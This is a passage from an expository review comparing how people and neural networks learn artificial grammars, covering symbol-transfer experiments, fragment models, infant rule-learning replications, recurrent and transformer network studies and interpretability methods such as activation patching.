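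Spurious correlation removal scores clearly separated the intact autoencoder from the broken ones, but could not reliably rank good autoencoders or identify a perfect one. Beating a random baseline is therefore not enough to validate a score. Testing a perfect autoencoder, or oracle, revealed a fault that testing degraded ones had not. Researchers can build an oracle only where they have planted the features themselves.

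### Subtracting a random network's score

A researcher can also randomise the network under study instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the Pythia language models and from versions of them with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, a language model could describe the autoencoder latents from random networks about as accurately as those from trained ones.

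A random transformer normally receives the same word as the same list of numbers each time, and its random layers preserve much of this regularity, so an autoencoder can find latents that respond to particular words. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random list, the descriptions of the latents became nearly useless.

The latents nevertheless differed in kind. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, in both early and late layers. In trained networks, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of words. Training had changed what later layers represented, rather than keeping the single-word latents and adding abstract ones.

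This closely resembles Reber and Perruchet's case in which both groups score 60 per cent. Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's gives a difference near zero, although the two scores come from different features. The same objection therefore applies to using the difference to measure how much the network learned. The difference could even be negative for a property that training makes harder to read, such as the identity of a particular word.

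But Heap and colleagues concluded only that if random and trained networks get the same score, a high score alone is not evidence of learned computation. This conclusion does not need the additivity assumption. They used the random network to check the measure, much as Reber and Perruchet wanted to use control groups to check the test strings.

Networks also make it easier to check whether learners with equal scores got the same items right. A researcher can save a copy of a network before training, then test the untrained and trained versions on the same items and compare their answers one by one. If each gets 60 of 100 items right, they may be the same 60, or the trained network may have got all 40 that the untrained one missed and only 20 of the others. Psychologists cannot make this comparison as cleanly, because a person who takes the test before training has already seen the test strings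 when they take it again. The researcher can also repeat the comparison with many random starting points to see how much the baseline varies by chance.

For a network trained on an artificial grammar, the equivalent of a person who studied nothing is a network with random weights. A closer control would be a network with the same architecture, trained for just as long on strings of the same lengths with the same letters in scrambled order. If a probe reads bracket depth equally well from both trained networks, its success is not evidence that the one trained on the grammar learned about nesting.

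Researchers could also run a crossover with networks by training two copies with the same starting weights on different grammars, then giving both the same test. Any preference that both copies kept equally would cancel out. As with people, a preference would not cancel out if one grammar removed it and the other did not, but with networks the researchers could measure it in each copy before and after training.

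## Does transfer to new symbols show that abstract rules were stored?

Even with balanced test strings and trained control groups, people may have learned fragments slightly longer than the ones the experimenter balanced. A transfer test aims to rule out fragments of every length. The experimenter changes all the letters between training and test but keeps the grammar, so that MSSVS might become JDDBD. Someone who has stored only MS, SS, SV and VS has never seen any part of JDDBD. If they can still tell legal strings from illegal ones, they seem to know something that does not depend on the letters.

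*Artificial Grammar Learning and the Transfer of Sequential Dependencies* (Tunney, 1999) describes such an experiment, which Arthur Reber published in 1969. Participants memorised sets of strings from a finite-state grammar and found the task easier as they went on. They kept this advantage when Reber changed the letters, but not when he changed the grammar. Reber concluded that people learn abstract structures and then assign particular symbols to them. Transfer became the main evidence for the rule account.

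### How well people transfer

Later experiments mostly asked people to judge new strings instead of memorising them. Scores after a change of letters are typically between 55 and 60 per cent, and untrained people have sometimes done as well. Redington and Chater thought untrained control groups were especially important in these experiments, because people who cannot use the letters they remember have more reason to learn from the test strings. Doubled letters also stay doubled when the letters change, and they strongly affected untrained people in Reber and Perruchet's experiments.

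Some experiments did have suitable controls. Altmann, Dienes and Goode (1995) had people study strings of letters and then judge sequences of musical tones. These participants scored 56 per cent, compared with 49 for controls. People who studied tones and were tested on letters scored 54 per cent, compared with 50 for untrained controls and 48 for a group that had studied random tones. Mark St. John and David Shanks found that participants scored 59 per cent after a change of letters, compared with 51 for controls. Participants who kept the same letters scored 60 per cent, so changing the letters lowered scores by only one point. Redington and Chater concluded that transfer is probably real, though small.

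Changing the symbols usually lowers performance more than it did in St. John and Shanks's experiment, and the drop is not due only to the difficulty of working out what each new symbol stands for. Dienes and Altmann had people study sequences of colours and judge sequences of colour names, or the reverse, so the correspondence was obvious. According to Tunney, performance with the new symbols was still only 76 per cent of performance with the old ones. Some of what people learn therefore seems to stay tied to the symbols they learned it with.

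### Rules, analogies and fragments

On the rule account, people can apply what they stored directly to the new strings. Brooks and John Vokey adapted the exemplar account in 1991 by proposing that people draw an analogy between new strings and remembered ones when the test begins. Someone who remembers MSSSSV can see that JDDDDB has the same form, with one letter, then four of another, then a third. On this view, they don't need to have noticed the form of MSSSSV before seeing JDDDDB.

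Brooks and Vokey found that legality and similarity to a training string both still affected people's judgements after the letters changed. But Pierre Perruchet found in 1994 that the similar strings also contained more familiar fragments, the same confound that Knowlton and Squire reported.

Redington and Chater argued that people might do the same thing with fragments. If MS often begins a training string and JD begins a test string, a person can suppose that J stands for M and D for S, then check whether other remembered fragments fit the rest of the string. They distinguished abstract knowledge from knowledge that is merely "abstractable". Anyone who remembers the letters of a string can work out its pattern of repetitions later, so we can't tell from success after a change of letters whether they worked it out during training or the test.

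### A fragment model that transfers

Redington and Chater turned this argument into a family of deliberately simple models. The version that stores triples works as follows.

1. During training, store every run of three adjacent letters.
2. Take a test string in new letters and look for a way to replace each new letter with a different old one so that every triple in the result is a stored one.
3. If there is such a replacement, call the string good. If there is none, call it bad.
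4. Accept half of the test strings, giving preference to the good ones and choosing at random where necessary.

Redington and Chater illustrate the matching with pairs instead of triples. Suppose the model has stored only VX and XV. The string BFBF is good, because replacing B with V and F with X gives VXVX, which contains only stored pairs. BFFB is bad, because it contains FF, and no one-to-one replacement can turn a doubled letter into VX or XV.

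In most of the simulations, half the test strings are legal, so the model accepts exactly half. If all 25 legal strings and 15 of the 25 illegal ones are good, it accepts 25 of those 40, chosen at random. On average, 62.5 per cent of its answers (25/40) are then correct.

The Reber and Allen strings show why triples work better than pairs. The illegal string MSSVSR becomes JDDBDH in the new letters. A model that has stored pairs can turn this into VRRXRM, whose pairs VR, RR, RX, XR and RM all occur in the training strings, so it accepts the string. VRRXRM is the only replacement whose pairs all occur in training, but its triples VRR and RRX never do, so a model that has stored triples rejects the string.

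Some versions of the model also mark where strings start and end. The illegal string SSVS becomes DDBD in the new letters, and a model that stores triples without these marks accepts it, because SSV and SVS both occur in the training string MSSVS. But every training string starts with MS, MV or VX, so a model that marks the start has no stored opening with a doubled letter and rejects DDBD. This matches the rule that legal strings never start with a doubled letter, although the model has stored only particular letters. David Shanks and Mark St. John had suggested in 1994 that people might notice this rule consciously. Four of the 25 illegal strings in the standard test (SSVS, MMVRX, VVXRM and RRRXV) start with a doubled letter, and rejecting just these four while accepting everything else gives a score of 58 per cent, about as high as most transfer scores.

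### Where people beat the models

Redington and Chater ran 15 models on the strings from earlier experiments. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that people and four of the models gave after the symbols were changed. The whole-string model accepts a test string only if some replacement of its symbols turns it into a complete training string.

| Strings from | People | Pairs | Triples | Triples, starts and ends marked | Whole strings |
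|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Vokey | 56 | 50 | 62 | 67 | 52 |
| St. John and Shanks | 59 | 50 | 68 | 72 | 48 |
| Altmann and colleagues, experiments 1 and 2 | 55 | 51 | 53 | 66 | 48 |
| Altmann and colleagues, experiment 3 | 58 | 53 | 61 | 70 | 69 |
| Altmann and colleagues, experiment 4 | 65 | 52 | 58 | 59 | 61 |

Pairs alone are nearly useless, because almost any string can be made to fit them. Triples with marked starts and ends give higher scores than people's in four of the five rows, so a score of 55 or 60 per cent after a change of letters is not enough to show that people stored rules. The low scores for whole strings are weaker evidence against Brooks and Vokey, because their theory allows a test string to resemble a training string without matching it exactly.

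The exception is Altmann and colleagues' fourth experiment, in which people studied sequences of graphic symbols and then judged sequences of written syllables. They scored 65 per cent, while people who had studied scrambled sequences scored 49 per cent. No fragment model scored above 59 per cent, and the whole-string model scored 61 per cent.

Redington and Chater replied that the models had faced a harder task. In nearly all the experiments, each old symbol corresponded to the same new symbol throughout the test. The models started again with every string, as if the experimenter had changed the correspondence each time. If the correspondence changes with every string, even someone who knows the whole grammar cannot tell some legal strings from illegal ones. For example, VXV is legal and MSM is illegal, but both consist of one letter, a different letter and then the first letter again.

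If each new letter always replaces the same old one, people can work out the code. In Redington and Chater's example, a person remembers only that training strings began with MS, MV or VX, and then sees JDHBHF, BFHHHH and JBHFJ. Both D and B follow an initial J, so J must be M, the only opening letter with two possible successors. B follows J and also begins a string, so B is V. F follows an initial B, so F is X. D must then be S, and H is R by elimination. The first string is illegal (MSRVRX in the original letters), but the reasoning still works because its first pair is legal.

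A person who had worked out the code could use stored fragments as well as if the letters had not changed. On the strings from the fourth experiment, the triples model scored 83 per cent with the original symbols, while people scored 65 per cent with new ones. Fragments could therefore account for the human score. But Redington and Chater did not simulate a learner that works out the code gradually, so they showed only that this explanation is possible. They also had considerable freedom, since they could choose among 15 models and assume that people forget some fragments. They acknowledged that it was hard to imagine a transfer result that would refute fragment models as a group, and offered the models as null hypotheses for testing richer theories, not as descriptions of what people do.

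Rebecca Gomez and Roger Schvaneveldt found in 1994 that people who had studied whole strings could transfer to new symbols but people who had studied only pairs could not, which agrees with the models. But Tunney reports that people who had studied isolated triples could not transfer either, although the triples model did so easily on the same strings. This counts against the idea that knowing triples is enough. However, these people may not have learned the triples well enough, or people may search for replacements less thoroughly than the model does.

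### Repetition patterns

The fragment model may replace the new letters with any old ones, so when it classifies each string separately, only the pattern of repeated symbols can affect the result. The same is true of an exact analogy to a whole string. Both alternatives to stored rules therefore predict that repetitions should matter most.

Tunney explains why knowledge other than repetition patterns is harder to transfer. A person can check a repetition pattern by looking at one test string. But all strings of four different symbols have the same repetition pattern, so a person who knows which symbols can follow which must compare several test strings to work out what each new symbol stands for.

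Gomez, LouAnn Gerken and Schvaneveldt tested this directly in *The basis of transfer in artificial grammar learning* (2000) by training people on grammars with and without repeated symbols. People learned a lot about the order of the training symbols, but they transferred only when the grammar had repetitions. This counts against the idea that people routinely work out the code and then apply everything they know, and therefore against Redington and Chater's explanation of Altmann's fourth experiment.

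Tunney and Altmann (1999), in *The Transfer Effect in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found a simpler explanation for the transfer that Altmann, Dienes and Goode had reported. They replicated the effect, but people's answers showed they were using a single cue to reject some of the illegal sequences. When Tunney and Altmann removed the cue, people could no longer tell legal sequences from illegal ones in the new symbols. The thesis identifies the cue as an illegal first symbol. In the grammar from Altmann's third and fourth experiments, every legal sequence begins with one of two symbols, and neither appears in any other position.

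This may be why people did better than the models in the fourth experiment. A person who sees many test sequences can notice that one starts with an unusual symbol, but the models can't make that comparison because they keep no information from one test sequence to the next. If so, people's advantage came from comparing first symbols rather than from any deeper knowledge of the grammar.

Witt and Vinter (2011) count both of these studies, along with Lotz and Kinder (2006), among the evidence that repetitions are crucial to transfer. Tunney's conclusion is less strict. Across 17 experiments, people could sometimes transfer knowledge about symbols that do not repeat, but they were not equally sensitive to this information and to repetitions. When a language also contained repetitions, they did not seem to learn the order of its other symbols at all. People might therefore be able to work out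 how new symbols correspond to old ones, but rarely do so when repetitions offer an easier way.

Other properties of a set of strings survive a change of letters. *Information theory and artificial grammar learning* reports that people's judgements follow a string's local redundancy rather than its legality, even when the test uses new letters. Beesley, in *Syntactic transfer in artificial grammar learning*, points out that legal strings tend to vary less than randomly made ones because they all come from the same structure. Someone who noticed either property could score above chance without learning a rule.

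Some evidence suggests that people abstract at test rather than during training. In one experiment from Gomez's *Transfer and complexity in artificial grammar learning* (1997), reviewed by Tunney, people pressed a key for each letter as it appeared. Illegal triples slowed trained people more than untrained ones, but this difference disappeared when the letters changed. Knowledge stored independently of the letters should have been available immediately with the new ones. In a second experiment, only people who were good at recognising fragments of the training strings could apply what they knew to new letters. But Knowlton and Squire's amnesic patients recognised fragments poorly and still transferred, so transfer does not always require good conscious memory.

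A pattern of repetitions is abstract in Redington and Chater's sense, because it does not depend on which letters are used, but it is not the grammar itself. Someone who knew only that strings never start with a doubled letter would know almost nothing about the states and arrows in the Reber and Allen diagram.

### Marcus's infants

The most famous claim about abstract rules concerns seven-month-old infants. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played infants two minutes of three-syllable sequences. Some infants heard only the pattern ABA, as in *ga ti ga*, and others heard only ABB, as in *ga ti ti*. The infants then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 infants looked longer towards the loudspeaker when it played the unfamiliar pattern. The average looking time was 9.0 seconds for the unfamiliar pattern and 6.3 seconds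 for the familiar one.

Since all the test syllables were new, infants could not rely on knowing which syllables follow which. Another experiment compared AAB with ABB, so infants could not succeed just by noticing whether a sequence contained a doubled syllable. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn algebraic rules, in which a placeholder such as A can stand for any syllable. They also found that a simple recurrent network, an older kind of neural network that reads one item at a time, could not distinguish the patterns. It adjusted its connections for each word separately, so it had learned nothing about new words.

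These patterns consist entirely of repetitions, like the ones that seem to produce transfer in adults. Marcus, Fernandes and Johnson (2007) found that infants learned the patterns from speech but not from tones, instruments or animal noises. But infants could recognise a pattern in these other sounds if they had first heard it in speech.

Later research has made the basic result doubtful. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of more than 60 experiments and found an overall effect, but also large differences between experiments and signs that researchers had left failures unpublished. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the 1999 experiments as closely as possible, with the original recordings and 96 infants at four Dutch laboratories. The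 infants looked at the familiar pattern for 6.52 seconds and the unfamiliar one for 6.60 seconds. These results were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which is only moderate evidence against an effect.

A larger study, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025), tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months at 30 laboratories, using new recordings. It found no sign of rule learning overall, or in 30 of the 31 samples, and a Bayesian analysis strongly favoured no effect. In *Brief Report*, 86 of the same infants took a version of the task twice, six months apart, and showed no evidence of rule learning at either age.

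These failures do not prove that infants cannot learn the patterns. Looking time measures interest, and an infant may notice a difference without finding either pattern more interesting. LouAnn Gerken found in 2006 that slightly older infants looked longer at the familiar pattern, the opposite of the 1999 result. If some infants prefer what is familiar and others prefer what is new, their average could show no preference. Geambașu and colleagues also suggest that English syllables may have been too strange for Dutch infants to get used to in two minutes. But the 1999 result is no longer good evidence that seven-month-olds readily learn rules from a couple of minutes of speech.

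### Changing a transformer's symbols

A transformer cannot take a transfer test the way a person can. It first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. If the training data contained M but not J, the embedding for J still holds its random starting values, and the network has not learned to predict J as the next token. It could therefore fail on JDDBD even if it had learned the grammar perfectly, because its later layers would receive numbers unlike any they had processed in training. Marcus's simple recurrent network had much the same difficulty.

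The researcher could solve this by copying the embedding of M to J, S to D and so on, for both input and output. The network would then treat JDDBD exactly as it treats MSSVS. But any network would do this, including one that had memorised the training strings whole, so success on the new symbols would not show that the network had stored abstract rules.

A compromise is to train new embeddings on strings in the new symbols while freezing the rest of the network. Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, did this with a much larger change, from artificial brackets to English. They first trained small transformers, with eight million weights each, on one of three languages with 250 types of bracket. In *nested*, the brackets balance and never cross, as in a Dyck language. In *flat*, they balance but may cross, so `([)]` is legal. *flat_shuffle*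 is like *flat*, except that each run of 16 tokens uses only eight types of bracket.

They then adapted each network to simple English stories. At first they trained only the embeddings for reading and predicting tokens. Later they also trained the last layer and some scaling weights in the other layers. The table shows the average loss on English, where lower is better. A loss of 2.4 means that the network typically gave the actual next token a probability of e^(−2.4), or about 9 per cent. A loss of 1.2 corresponds to about 30 per cent.

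| First trained on | New embeddings only | Last layer and scaling weights also trained |
|---|---|---|
| *nested* | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| *flat* | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| *flat_shuffle* | 2.4 | 2.0 |

None of the bracket networks came close to the loss of 1.2 reached by a network trained on English from the start. Among the bracket languages, *flat_shuffle* gave better results than the other two. The language with properly nested phrases, which might seem most like English, gave the worst result when only the embeddings changed.

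Budnikov and Yamshchikov looked for signs that the networks had carried the structure of brackets over to English. After the first stage of training, the embeddings formed two clusters, one for opening brackets and one for closing brackets. If this structure had carried over, the networks might have sorted English words into "openers" and "closers", but they did not. Budnikov and Yamshchikov compare the result to reservoir computing, in which a fixed network supplies a large stock of arbitrary calculations and training adjusts only how other parts use them. The frozen layers may therefore have contributed useful calculations rather than rules about brackets.

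Budnikov and Yamshchikov do not report results from training only the embeddings of a network with random weights, or of one first trained on scrambled brackets. The differences between the three languages show that earlier training had an effect, but not how much it contributed to each network's success.

Even with better controls, successful transfer would not show that a network had stored rules. Training new embeddings is a search for a code that matches new symbols to old ones, like the search Redington and Chater described in people. If the network learns to give J nearly the same embedding as M, it can reuse whatever it learned about M, including the fragments that contain M. Researchers can check for this by comparing the new embeddings with the old ones, whereas psychologists cannot see how a person has matched the letters.

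A more informative test would use no new tokens. The researcher could assign letters to roles at random for every training string, as Bruce Whittlesea and Michael Dorken did in one of their 1993 experiments on people, but never repeat J within a string. In the test strings, J would fill a role that the pattern repeats. Every letter's embedding would have been trained, but no stored fragment would contain two Js. If the network still predicted the second J, it would have to be comparing positions within the string, which would be good evidence that it had learned something independent of the letters.

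Even this result would concern only patterns of repetition, not the whole grammar, because strings such as VXV and MSM are indistinguishable when the letters keep changing. It would also apply only to a network trained with letters reshuffled for every string. Reshuffling makes memorised fragments nearly useless, which encourages the network to compare positions. A network that always saw the same letters in the same roles could have learned the fragments instead.

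## Do people and neural networks learn the same grammar in the same way?

Psychologists have trained neural networks on Reber's grammars since the late 1980s. At first they mainly asked whether a network could learn such a grammar. Later studies used the harder test of whether networks make the same mistakes as people.

### A recurrent network on Reber's grammar

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, used the finite-state grammar from Reber's 1967 experiment. Their network read one letter at a time and predicted the next. It had a small set of hidden units between its input and output. After each letter, the network copied the activity of these units and used the copy, its only memory of the string, as extra input with the next letter.

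The network needed a memory because every letter appears on two arrows in the diagram. After TX, a legal string continues with S or X, but after TXX it continues with T or V. A network that received only the current letter would have to predict all four after every X.

Cleeremans and colleagues gave the network three hidden units and trained it on 60,000 strings. They tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3 per cent were legal. It accepted all the legal strings and rejected all the others. It also made correct predictions throughout legal strings of more than 100 letters, although no training string had more than 30.

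They then recorded the hidden units' activity after each letter in a sample of strings and grouped similar patterns together. The groups matched the states of the diagram, so strings that had reached the same state produced similar activity even when their last letters differed. Within each group, the patterns differed slightly depending on the path the string had taken.

This was an early case of interpretability research on a synthetic language, since the researchers knew the grammar and looked for its structure inside a trained network. But the match with the diagram depended on the network's size, and networks with more hidden units than they needed could pass the same tests without forming a clear group for each state. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) found that a network with 15 hidden units had a single group for only two of the states.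 The groups for the other states were split by the last arrow taken, which doesn't affect what can come next. The researchers called the close match in the small network "rather the exception than the rule".

When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a 15-unit network on 21 legal strings of three to eight letters, it also learned a length limit that the grammar does not have. After TSSXXV it predicted P or V, but after TSSSXXV it predicted only V, because continuing with P would have made the string longer than eight letters.

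In another run, they froze the weights every 50 passes through the training strings and tested the network. At first, its predictions reflected only how common each letter was. Later they depended on the current letter, then on the last two letters, and eventually on five or more. Whether the network appeared to have learned fragments or something longer therefore depended on when the researchers tested it.

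A network can learn different things from two grammars that allow exactly the same strings. In one of the 1989 grammars, a string's last letter depended on its first, with other letters in between. When the first letter did not affect the probabilities of the middle letters, the network predicted both possible last letters equally. When the first letter made some middle paths slightly more likely, the network predicted the correct last letter 66.9 per cent of the time and the wrong one 11.3 per cent. The test strings did not have this bias, so the network had learned to retain the first letter through the middle. Networks in the 1991 study did better on both versions, with 75 per cent on the unbiased version and 100 per cent on the biased one.

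### Judging models by which strings they find hard

A network that never makes a mistake is a poor model of people who are right about 63 per cent of the time. But matching their average score is not enough either. Suppose that one learner judges strings by familiar fragments, while another knows part of the diagram and guesses the rest. On the four kinds of string in a balanced test, they might give these percentages of correct answers:

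| Test strings | Example | Fragment learner | Partial-rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, common fragments | MSVS | 90% | 60% |
| Legal, rare fragments | VXRM | 30% | 60% |
| Illegal, common fragments | SSVS | 30% | 60% |
| Illegal, rare fragments | MSRV | 90% | 60% |
| Average | | 60% | 60% |

The averages are equal, but the learners differ on every kind of string.

*Connectionist and Memory-Array Models of Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, 1992) compared models with people string by string. Dienes combined data from 132 people who had taken the Reber and Allen test in two studies. He ranked the 25 legal and 25 illegal strings separately by how often people judged them correctly, then checked whether the same strings were hard for each model. The two studies gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.68 for legal strings and 0.59 for illegal ones, so the order was stable enough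 to test the models against.

Most of the models were simple networks without hidden units. Each learned to predict the features of a string from one another, and tended to accept a test string if its predictions matched the string closely. Some used the Hebb rule, which strengthens the connection between two features whenever they occur together. Others used the delta rule, which changes a connection only if the prediction was wrong:

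change in weight = learning rate × (actual value − predicted value) × input

Under the delta rule, a letter gains little weight as a predictor if other letters already predict the same thing. Dienes also tested models that store whole training strings. The table shows some of the results. The accuracy is the highest each model could reach without repeating its errors much more consistently than people did. A correlation must be at least 0.34 to be statistically significant.

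| Model | Accuracy | Correlation with people, legal strings | Correlation with people, illegal strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb rule, using letters on both sides and pairs | 83% | −0.20 | 0.54 |
| Delta rule, using earlier letters only (four versions) | 67 to 73% | −0.17 to 0.02 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Delta rule, using letters on both sides (four versions) | 70 to 78% | 0.56 to 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
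| Stored strings, all letter positions equally important | 71% | −0.08 | 0.41 |

All these models would have passed if Dienes had looked at average scores alone. Only the delta-rule networks that used letters on both sides also predicted which legal strings people found hard.

None of the three accounts of human learning quite fits what these networks learned. The networks accept strings that can be made by adding and subtracting training strings. For example, MSVRX minus MSV leaves RX in the fourth and fifth positions, and adding this to VXM gives VXMRX. This string is illegal, but a version of the network that codes only single letters would accept it, while one that also codes pairs would reject it because MR never occurs in training. Thirteen of the 25 legal test strings could be made this way from the training strings, and 11 of those were among the 13 that people found easiest.

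Dienes acknowledged that an average ranking may not describe any individual, which was also a problem with the starlings. The networks that did best in his comparison also could not transfer what they learned to new letters.

Researchers now use the same method to compare language models with people on difficult English sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranks seven types of sentence by difficulty and finds that larger models' rankings are generally closer to people's. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) also compares individual sentences. Models of all sizes matched people well on which types were hard, but larger models were better at predicting which sentences within a type were hard. A model can therefore match people on sentence types and still differ from them on individual sentences.

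### Four grammars and two kinds of network

In earlier studies, networks usually had far more training than people. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2020) lists studies that used from about 1,000 training strings to more than 200,000, counting repetitions. Alamia and colleagues trained their own networks on 500 strings, close to the 480 that each of their 56 human participants judged.

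Each participant worked with one of four grammars. The first two, A and B, were finite-state. In the third, which was context-free, the second half of each string gave the partners of the letters in the first half, in reverse order. The fourth gave the partners in the same order, which a stack cannot handle, so it was context-sensitive, the next level up in formal language theory. If P is paired with T and N with H, PPN becomes PPNHTT in the third grammar and PPNTTH in the fourth. Unlike Reber's participants, these participants saw both legal and illegal strings and learned after each answer whether they were right.

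The feedforward networks received each string all at once, while the recurrent networks received it one letter at a time. Alamia and colleagues tested several network sizes. At each size, they tried 120 combinations of depth and learning rate for each type of network, and trained each network from 20 random starting points. For each grammar, they chose the network of each type whose final accuracy was closest to people's, then compared its progress during training with people's progress.

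| Grammar | Recurrent network and people | Feedforward network and people |
|---|---|---|
| A (finite-state) | Different, but closer than feedforward | Different |
| B (finite-state) | No difference found | No difference found |
| Context-free | No difference found | Different |
| Context-sensitive | No difference found | Different |

Because the networks were chosen for their closeness to people, the feedforward networks' failure to match people on three of the grammars is stronger evidence than the recurrent networks' success on two of the same three. On grammar B, the data were inconclusive about whether there was a difference. People also did poorly on it, so even a weak model could match them.

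The recurrent network's advantage also depended on the amount of training. With about 10,000 training strings, both types of network scored around 75 per cent on the context-free and context-sensitive grammars.

No participant could state any rule of grammar A or B, but participants answered questions about A better than questions about B. Alamia and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks are better models of conscious learning, and that feedforward networks may capture unconscious learning. This remains speculative because they had data on people's awareness for only two finite-state grammars.

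### Language models given the task in a prompt

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) ran three artificial-language experiments on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The examples were in the prompt, so the models' weights did not change. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the results may not apply to current models.

In the first experiment, the models saw invented nouns, some with the regular plural ending *-ka* and others with irregular endings, and then supplied plurals for new nouns. When five of the nine training nouns were regular, adults in the original study used *-ka* for 65 per cent of new nouns, o3-mini for 76 per cent and GPT-4o for 42 per cent. When only three were regular, adults used it for 52 per cent, o3-mini for 57 per cent and GPT-4o for 5 per cent.

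Ma and Xu then asked the models what patterns they had noticed. o3-mini's answers correctly identified *-ka* as the regular ending in 17 of 30 runs. GPT-4o's answers mentioned a regular pattern in eight runs, but never identified it correctly.

The second experiment used sentences in which each content word followed a marker word from its own class. People quickly learned the word order but struggled to learn which markers went with which content words. GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors overall than people, but the similar accuracy concealed different kinds of errors. It rejected all the illegal sentences, whatever was wrong with them, and about 40 per cent of the legal ones.

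GPT-4o could describe the two classes of word but not which markers went with which content words. It rejected sentences with wrong pairings, but it also rejected so many legal sentences that it may just have been rejecting unfamiliar ones, so its answers don't show that it had knowledge it could not report. o3-mini rejected nearly everything, and in many runs its explanation was that it had compared sentences with memorised examples. This fits its answers, but a model's account of its own processing may be no more reliable than a person's explanation after the fact.

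The third experiment used grammars A and B from Alamia and colleagues, with 120 strings instead of 480. Like people, both models improved with feedback, did better on grammar A than on grammar B, and answered questions about A more accurately. However, people answered multiple-choice questions, while the models had to write their own answers.

### Equal success, different internal activity

Good performance can also come from very different internal activity. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught 102 adults an artificial language over seven days and scanned their brains on the first day. They also trained small transformers of the same design on that language. One learned to predict the next word, while another learned from labelled examples to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The second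 scored 100 per cent on new sentences, while people peaked at 79 per cent.

Yang and colleagues measured how different the activity was for every pair of sentences, within each network and each brain, and then correlated these lists of differences, because brain scans and network activations cannot be matched number by number. The two transformers' lists correlated with each other at only about 0.08, although both had learned their tasks. The network trained to predict words matched the brain data best, even though the people had been judging sentences. A third network learned to judge sentences from rewards and averaged 96 per cent, but showed no reliable match with the brain data.

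### Differences that matter for experimental design

The amount of training is hard to match fairly. An experimenter can give people and networks the same number of strings, but people already have years of experience with language and reading. Training a network until its accuracy matches people's may require many more strings. A safer method is to save copies of the network throughout training and compare people with several of them. A language model that learns from a prompt is a different case, because it has already learned from a huge amount of text. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses artificial languages to compare learning from a prompt with further training of the weights.

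Training on so much human text can also make a language model seem more humanlike than it is. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) warns that a model may reproduce human grammatical errors because they appear in its training data. A small network trained only on artificial strings cannot pick up human errors this way.

Motivation affects people's scores, since they may be bored or try to guess what the experimenter wants. These problems don't affect a network trained from scratch, but the experimenter has to choose what it learns to do, and that choice strongly affected the internal activity of the networks Yang and colleagues trained. Prompted models also need suitable instructions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that earlier tests of transformers on nested sentences had not prompted the models. In a later test, a large model did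 better than people on almost all such sentences.

People also forget earlier symbols more readily than transformers do, so similar scores on short strings may not continue on longer ones.

An experimenter can retrain a network from the same starting weights and change one thing, such as a single training string, which is impossible with a person. Experimenters can also train a network from different random weights to check whether a result is reliable. In the study by Yang and colleagues, ten copies of the network that learned from labelled sentences had similar internal activity, but the brain areas they matched varied greatly from copy to copy. Such copies are not equivalent to ten participants, who differ in experience, memory and strategy. Ma and Xu's repeated runs of GPT-4o, which used a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers, are not equivalent to separate participants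 either.

### What intervention could settle

Researchers could intervene on a network to find out whether it abstracts during training or only at the test, a question that remains open for people. They could freeze the weights after training and then give the test described earlier, in which familiar letters fill new roles, presenting each string separately. The network could not learn from this test, so whatever let it succeed must have been in place by the end of training. But it might still be comparing each new string with particular strings it had stored, as in the exemplar account.

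Activation patching could help show whether a network uses an abstract pattern or particular letters. Suppose a network has learned patterns like VXXV and MSMS, so that it predicts V after VXX and S after MSM. The experimenter copies the activity at the third letter of VXX into the same position in MSM. If the network now predicts M, the copied activity encoded something like "repeat the first letter". If it predicts V, the activity encoded that particular letter. If it still predicts S, the copied activity did not determine the prediction. The experimenter should test every layer, because a network that uses an abstract pattern in earlier layers must still select a particular letter by the last one. Repeating the test on checkpoints saved during training would show when the abstract pattern appeared.

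*A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier recurrent network that transferred to new symbols. Its main weights were frozen, and it learned only how the new symbols matched its existing code. Wang and colleagues object that the frozen weights may store the order of particular symbols as well as abstract patterns. Their own model uses separate networks for the two and combines their predictions. It can account for people's results, but they built in its ability to represent repetitions, so it does not show that a network would develop this ability by itself.

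Retraining could test the exemplar account. The experimenter would replace one training string with others that contain the same fragments, then check whether the retrained network is less likely to accept test strings that resemble the removed one. Patching could also show whether the extra groups in the 15-unit recurrent network matter. If swapping two patterns that represent the same state never changes a later prediction, the two patterns function as one state.

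Whether such a network has learned "the rules" would still depend on what counts as a rule. Intervening on the network would not settle whether people's knowledge is conscious, because a network's failure to describe a pattern is not evidence of unconscious knowledge. If a network abstracts during training, that shows only that a learner can do so, not that Reber's participants did. To find out whether people learn in a similar way, researchers would need to work out which strings the network's mechanism makes difficult and test whether people find the same strings hard.

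## Do transformers learn a grammar's rules or its local statistics?

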